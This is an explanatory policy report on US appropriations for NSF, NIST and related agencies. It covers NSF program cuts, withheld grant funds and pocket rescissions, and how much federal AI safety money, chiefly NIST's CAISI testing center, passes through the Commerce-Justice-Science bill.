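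Science policy writer Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's current plan with its FY2024 spending. The six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent. Funding fell by 40 percent for the social sciences, 27 percent for biology, 22 percent for geosciences and 17 percent for engineering. Funding for computing and the mathematical and physical sciences also fell by more than 5 percent. The technology directorate, which Congress created to turn research into products, grew by $283 million, or 46 percent, which accounts for only a third of what the others lost. Most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, mission support and polar programs.

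NSF made many of these cuts quietly. In June, *Science* reported that the agency was cutting the budgets of hundreds of programs, many by 20 to 30 percent. Widder quotes an internal memo that told staff not to discuss the cuts with researchers. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* reports that unnamed sources suspected NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program for independent research teams. NSF hasn't confirmed this. Cuts of that size are well above the 10 percent that normally triggers notice to the committees, but it is unclear whether NSF notified them.

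NSF also answers to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which releases appropriated money to agencies through documents called apportionments. In one apportionment, posted on OpenOMB as *Research and Related Activities*, OMB required NSF to submit an updated plan before departing from the spending plan it had sent on June 12. NSF has a strong reason to follow OMB when an apportionment conflicts with a joint explanatory statement, because an official who spends more than OMB has apportioned violates the Antideficiency Act, while ignoring the statement breaks no law.

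In another dispute, the administration claims that the Constitution forbids programs Congress chose to fund. In August 2026 the Justice Department told NSF that it could no longer run three education programs meant to increase racial and ethnic diversity in science. Congress had provided about $104 million for them, according to AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026). The department said NSF could move the money to other science education. Writing the programs into the act would not settle the dispute, because a statute cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids. Courts would have to decide whether the department is right.

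In its draft FY2027 statement, the Senate committee said NSF had not followed the earlier limits on directorate cuts. It rejected the administration's plan to close the social sciences directorate and told NSF to keep using its FY2024 negotiated indirect-cost rates. It also wanted NSF to announce funding opportunities on time, and expressed alarm that the administration had dismissed the whole National Science Board, which oversees the agency. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes these provisions and notes that the House did not address closing the directorate.

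The committee defended the social sciences in the statement, which NSF could ignore as it ignored the 5 percent limit. To bind the agency, Congress would have to write a minimum for each directorate into the act. Minimums would make it harder for NSF to move money when a field changes or a better proposal arrives, which is one reason Congress has preferred lump sums.

### The withheld research money

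NSF also held back money. By mid-September 2026 it had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point in FY2025, and had made 6,200 awards, down from 8,600. In *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, Quinn (2026) took these figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

*Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that the main cause was the White House's decision to withhold $1 billion for a project called the Grand Research Challenges. After the fiscal year ended, the *New York Times* put the amount at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, in a story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

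NSF gave other reasons for the decline. Its spokesperson told Physics Today that the previous fall's shutdown had affected the timing of awards, and that NSF was making longer and larger awards, which reduced paperwork for researchers (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026). Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that NSF's total funding for the year was "very commensurate" with earlier years.

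The shutdown probably explains some of the delay. Larger awards would explain a fall in the number of grants, but not the 22 percent fall in the money committed. The September figures also make the Republicans' claim hard to defend, even if it was true in June.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the President's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. He may delay spending for some practical reasons, but not because he disagrees with Congress's policy. GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to Availability of Funds for Grants* (2025) found that the National Institutes of Health had unlawfully withheld grant money. GAO's findings do not by themselves force an agency to spend. GAO does not appear to have ruled on NSF.

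NSF has a better legal defense than the health institutes had. Its research money is available for two years, so it has until September 30, 2027, to spend the FY2026 funds. If it spends them on the Grand Research Challenges, it will have moved money within a lump-sum appropriation, which *Lincoln v. Vigil* generally allows. The case against NSF would be stronger if it had no real plan for the money and was holding it back only to shrink programs that Congress wanted to keep.

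### Pocket rescissions

The President can ask Congress for a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. In a pocket rescission, he sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. The money is then lost even if Congress never votes on the request.

In August 2025 President Trump used this method to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Supreme Court declined to stop him, giving heavy weight to his authority over foreign affairs. On September 25, 2026, he used it on nearly $1 billion of mostly domestic spending, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election. PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) reports that most of the money was for refugees and unaccompanied minors. The list also included a program for minority entrepreneurs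 and a CJS-funded Justice Department office that works to reduce racial tensions.

GAO considers pocket rescissions illegal because they let the President cancel spending without Congress's approval, which the 1974 act requires. Collins agreed and accused OMB of usurping Congress's power. The administration cites a precedent from 1977, in which money expired after President Carter asked to cancel it. But Carter made his request well before the deadline, so Congress had time to act. That makes the precedent weak support for a request made with five days left. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision is not much stronger support, since its reasoning about foreign affairs doesn't apply to a Justice Department office.

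Democrats tried to restrict pocket rescissions in the current continuing resolution. Senate negotiators left the restriction out of their draft but included a temporary block on a rule requiring political appointees to approve grants, according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). NSF's unspent research money was safe from a pocket rescission this September because it would not expire for another year. Whatever remains of it next August will be close enough to expiring for the President to cancel it that way.

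## How much federal AI safety money passes through this bill?

Most federal AI safety money passes through the CJS bill only if AI safety is defined narrowly, as testing advanced AI systems and writing standards for them. NIST does most of the civilian work in this area, and for FY2026 Congress told it to spend at least $55 million on AI, including up to $10 million on CAISI. A broader definition also includes research into making AI safer, export controls on AI chips, and work by the military and the Energy Department's laboratories. The CJS bill funds only part of that work, and the government publishes no total for the rest.

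### CAISI's funding since FY2024

CAISI tests American and foreign AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its money comes from NIST's main research account, and the written instructions that accompany the bill list the amounts.

| Stage | CAISI | All of NIST's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $10 million | – |
| FY2025 | no amount set | $51 million |
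| FY2026, Senate committee | $6 million | – |
| FY2026, final agreement | up to $10 million | at least $55 million |
| FY2027, President's request | $27 million | $73 million |
| FY2027, House committee | up to $15 million | – |

The FY2024 figure, which dates from when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, comes from *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI. The post also gives $10 million for FY2025, but Congress set no such amount that year because the full-year continuing resolution came without an explanatory statement.

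NIST had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 and committed $38.2 million of it, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It planned to commit $70.0 million in FY2026, $14 million more than its new appropriation for AI. The appropriations therefore overstate NIST's AI activity in FY2025 and understate what it planned for FY2026. In its FY2026 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF had "failed to provide substantive spending plans" for FY2025, and it reduced their freedom to transfer money between accounts.

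The same report proposed $6 million for CAISI. It directed NIST to prioritize testing for AI capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm, and encouraged it to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release.

The final agreement provided more money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the joint explanatory statement, which gives "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand the work through CAISI. NIST could therefore spend $55 million on AI and nothing on CAISI and still follow the instruction. The instruction also isn't legally binding.

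People who lobby for this money have described the amounts imprecisely. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, described the $10 million maximum for CAISI as "allocated". The group's own news release, MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, made the opposite mistake, describing the $55 million minimum as "up to $55 million". In practice, CAISI seems to have fared well under the agreement, since NIST puts the center's existing budget at $11 million, slightly above the maximum.

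### The FY2027 proposals for CAISI

The President's request would more than double CAISI's budget, from $11 million to $27 million. This is the only program increase in a request that would cut NIST as a whole by more than half. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Some of CAISI's work is therefore about competition with China and the political content of models, so counting its whole budget as safety money slightly overstates the safety funding.

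With the increase, NIST would add 34 positions, including AI evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the technical positions would pay salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. NIST also expects the increase would let it publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029.

NIST's budget slides from June list the CAISI request as $28 million, not $27 million. The figures probably differ because the slides seem to measure the AI increase from the FY2026 appropriation, while the budget submission measures it from a base already adjusted for inflation.

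The House Appropriations Committee offered "up to $15,000,000", which is 50 percent more than the FY2026 maximum but well short of the request. NIST would also have to use that money to run a new grant program on the security of AI chips and ways to verify a chip's location. The committee didn't say how large the grants should be. If they totaled $5 million, CAISI would have no more for testing than it does now.

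The committee also gave NIST more AI work, including a voluntary security framework for AI systems and guidance on the risks of open-source models, each due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The committee did not specify funding for either.

The summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money would support. It gives no figure for CAISI.

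### Why NIST's total misleads

NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion in FY2025 to $1.85 billion in FY2026, but 96 percent of the increase was congressionally directed spending on projects outside the agency. The figures for NIST's main research account come from *NIST Budget Update*, two sets of slides from March and June by the agency's budget and policy directors, Gates and Szakal (2026).

| Research account, millions | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
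|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | $857.2 | $857.2 | $843.9 | $729.2 | $725.4 |
| Congressionally directed projects | $222.8 | $0 | $405.3 | $0 | $274.6 |
| Total | $1,080.0 | $857.2 | $1,249.2 | $729.2 | $1,000.0 |

The account grew by $392 million in FY2026, but funding for the laboratory programs, which include CAISI and the rest of NIST's AI work, fell by $13 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, nevertheless describes the account's full $1.25 billion as money for advances in fields such as AI and quantum science. About a third of that total went to the directed projects. Some of those projects may involve AI, but NIST's laboratories can't use the money.

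The House committee's FY2027 bill has the same problem. It appears to give the research account $271 million more than the President requested, but it gives the laboratories almost $4 million less.

AI funding rose from $51 million to $56 million even as the overall laboratory budget shrank. Quantum science gained $28 million and biotechnology $16 million. NIST's core measurement program, which maintains the basic standards the agency exists to provide, lost $57 million. Congress asked for more work on new technologies without adding money to the laboratories, so the increases came from cuts to older work.

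### Research grants and AI policy

NSF is probably the bill's largest source of money for AI safety research, but there is no official figure for how much it spends. In 2023 the agency joined the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in a $20 million program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which pays university researchers to work on the safety of machine-learning systems. Other safety researchers get their grants from general programs in computing or cybersecurity. In its FY2027 budget request, NSF treats AI as an investment across the whole foundation, so finding the safety share would mean reading each grant and deciding whether it counts.

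The FY2026 agreement also gave $30 million to a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power and data. Safety researchers can benefit from it, since many can't afford to run large models themselves. But researchers in every other part of AI can use it too, so counting the whole amount as safety funding would be misleading.

NTIA's share is smaller and just as hard to estimate. In 2024 the agency published reports on holding AI developers accountable and on models that anyone can download. It has no separate budget line for this work and funds it from its $50 million for salaries and expenses. Appropriators do not seem very interested in this work. The Senate committee's FY2026 instructions to NTIA were mostly about broadband, and the House committee's FY2027 instructions mention AI only as a tool for managing the radio spectrum.

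### Export controls

BIS has much more money than CAISI. It received $235 million for FY2026, $44 million more than the year before. For FY2027, the Congressional Research Service lists a request of $450 million. The House committee matched that amount, and the Senate draft would provide $414.2 million.

Only part of this funding concerns AI, because BIS also enforces controls on exports to Russia and on many goods unrelated to computing. The FY2026 agreement included at least $10 million more for enforcing licenses on chips sold to China, such as Nvidia's H200. The House committee's FY2027 report would add at least $16 million for data systems, partly to trace who has owned each controlled item, starting with advanced chips.

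People disagree about whether chip controls count as AI safety, but there is a reasonable case that they do. Training and running an advanced model takes large numbers of specialized chips, so limiting who can buy them may keep dangerous capabilities away from some governments and slow a race between countries. Tools for locating chips could also help verify a future agreement on AI.

But export controls neither show whether a model is dangerous nor make American models safer. The Senate committee's Republicans justify BIS's budget as protecting American technology from foreign adversaries, which is a different goal. BIS's FY2026 budget is also more than twenty times CAISI's maximum, so a combined total would mostly measure export controls. It is better to report the two separately.

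### What other bills fund

At least four other appropriations bills pay for work that could count as AI safety.

The defense bill funds DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has run programs on protecting machine-learning systems from deliberate deception. The Homeland Security bill funds the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which publishes guidance on using AI securely in power grids and other infrastructure. The Labor and Health bill funds the National Institutes of Health, which in 2022 began a four-year, $130 million program to build ethically sourced data sets for medical AI. Only a very broad definition of AI safety would include that program.

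The Energy and Water bill probably matters most. The President's FY2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, according to Government Executive (2026). The money would focus on improving energy systems and would support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Most of that is not safety work, but the department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Few civilian agencies could run such tests, because much of the relevant information is classified.

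None of these agencies publishes a total for AI safety spending. The closest thing to a government-wide account is the annual budget supplement from NITRD (2026), the federal program that coordinates computing research. It groups spending by broad research fields, so it doesn't distinguish projects that make AI safer from those that make it more capable.

The bill's share of federal AI safety money depends heavily on what counts as safety. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work in FY2027. The Energy Department would match that if just 6 percent of its $1.2 billion request counted as safety. Adding BIS's entire request to the CJS side would raise that threshold to 44 percent. NSF's grants would raise it further and the Pentagon's programs would lower it, both by unknown amounts.

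The narrow version of the claim is therefore sound, because most of the money that Congress publicly identifies for civilian testing and standards for advanced AI passes through the CJS bill. The sums are small, though, and CAISI's $10 million is only about $1 of every $8,000 in the bill. No good evidence supports the wide version, and it could well be false.

### How advocates ask for the money

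CAISI has no account of its own, so advocates have to ask the appropriators for a sentence in the written instructions as well as a larger NIST budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation organizes much of this lobbying. Its letter of April 21, 2026, to the leaders of the House committee and its CJS subcommittee had 26 signers, including AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software trade association.

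In its letter, the coalition appealed mainly to American competitiveness and the President's AI Action Plan, with a shorter passage on protecting the public from harm. That emphasis was sensible because Republicans controlled the committee and the coalition included businesses. The coalition asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not say by how much.

The House committee's bill gave the coalition half of what it wanted, raising CAISI's maximum by $5 million but cutting NIST's laboratories by 14 percent. Even the increase is hard to attribute to the letter, since the administration had asked for three times as much.

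The group has also lobbied for BIS and for the National AI Research Resource, and its January news release welcomed the money for all three together. Grouping them makes sense as a lobbying strategy, but it encourages readers to count standards, export controls and computing power together as AI safety money.

### The bills to put CAISI into law

No statute requires CAISI to exist. The Commerce Department set it up, then renamed it and changed its focus in 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. A future secretary could close it the same way.

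Several bills would change this. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the furthest along by the summer. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and have it evaluate AI's risks to national and economic security. Cooperation with companies would remain voluntary, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, so the center would still depend on developers agreeing to share their models.

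The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

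An authorization would prevent the department from abolishing CAISI on its own and give the center's supporters a number to cite, but appropriators could still give it $10 million, or nothing. The proposed authorization of $20 million could even do some harm, because it is less than the $27 million the administration requested for FY2027, and House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level. The House often waives those rules, however.

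Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), that includes a section on CAISI. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would write CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. Congress could approve the center as part of that larger deal, or the dispute over state laws could hold it up.

Any of these bills that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. For now, the continuing resolution funds CAISI at roughly last year's rate, without the money for its 34 new positions.
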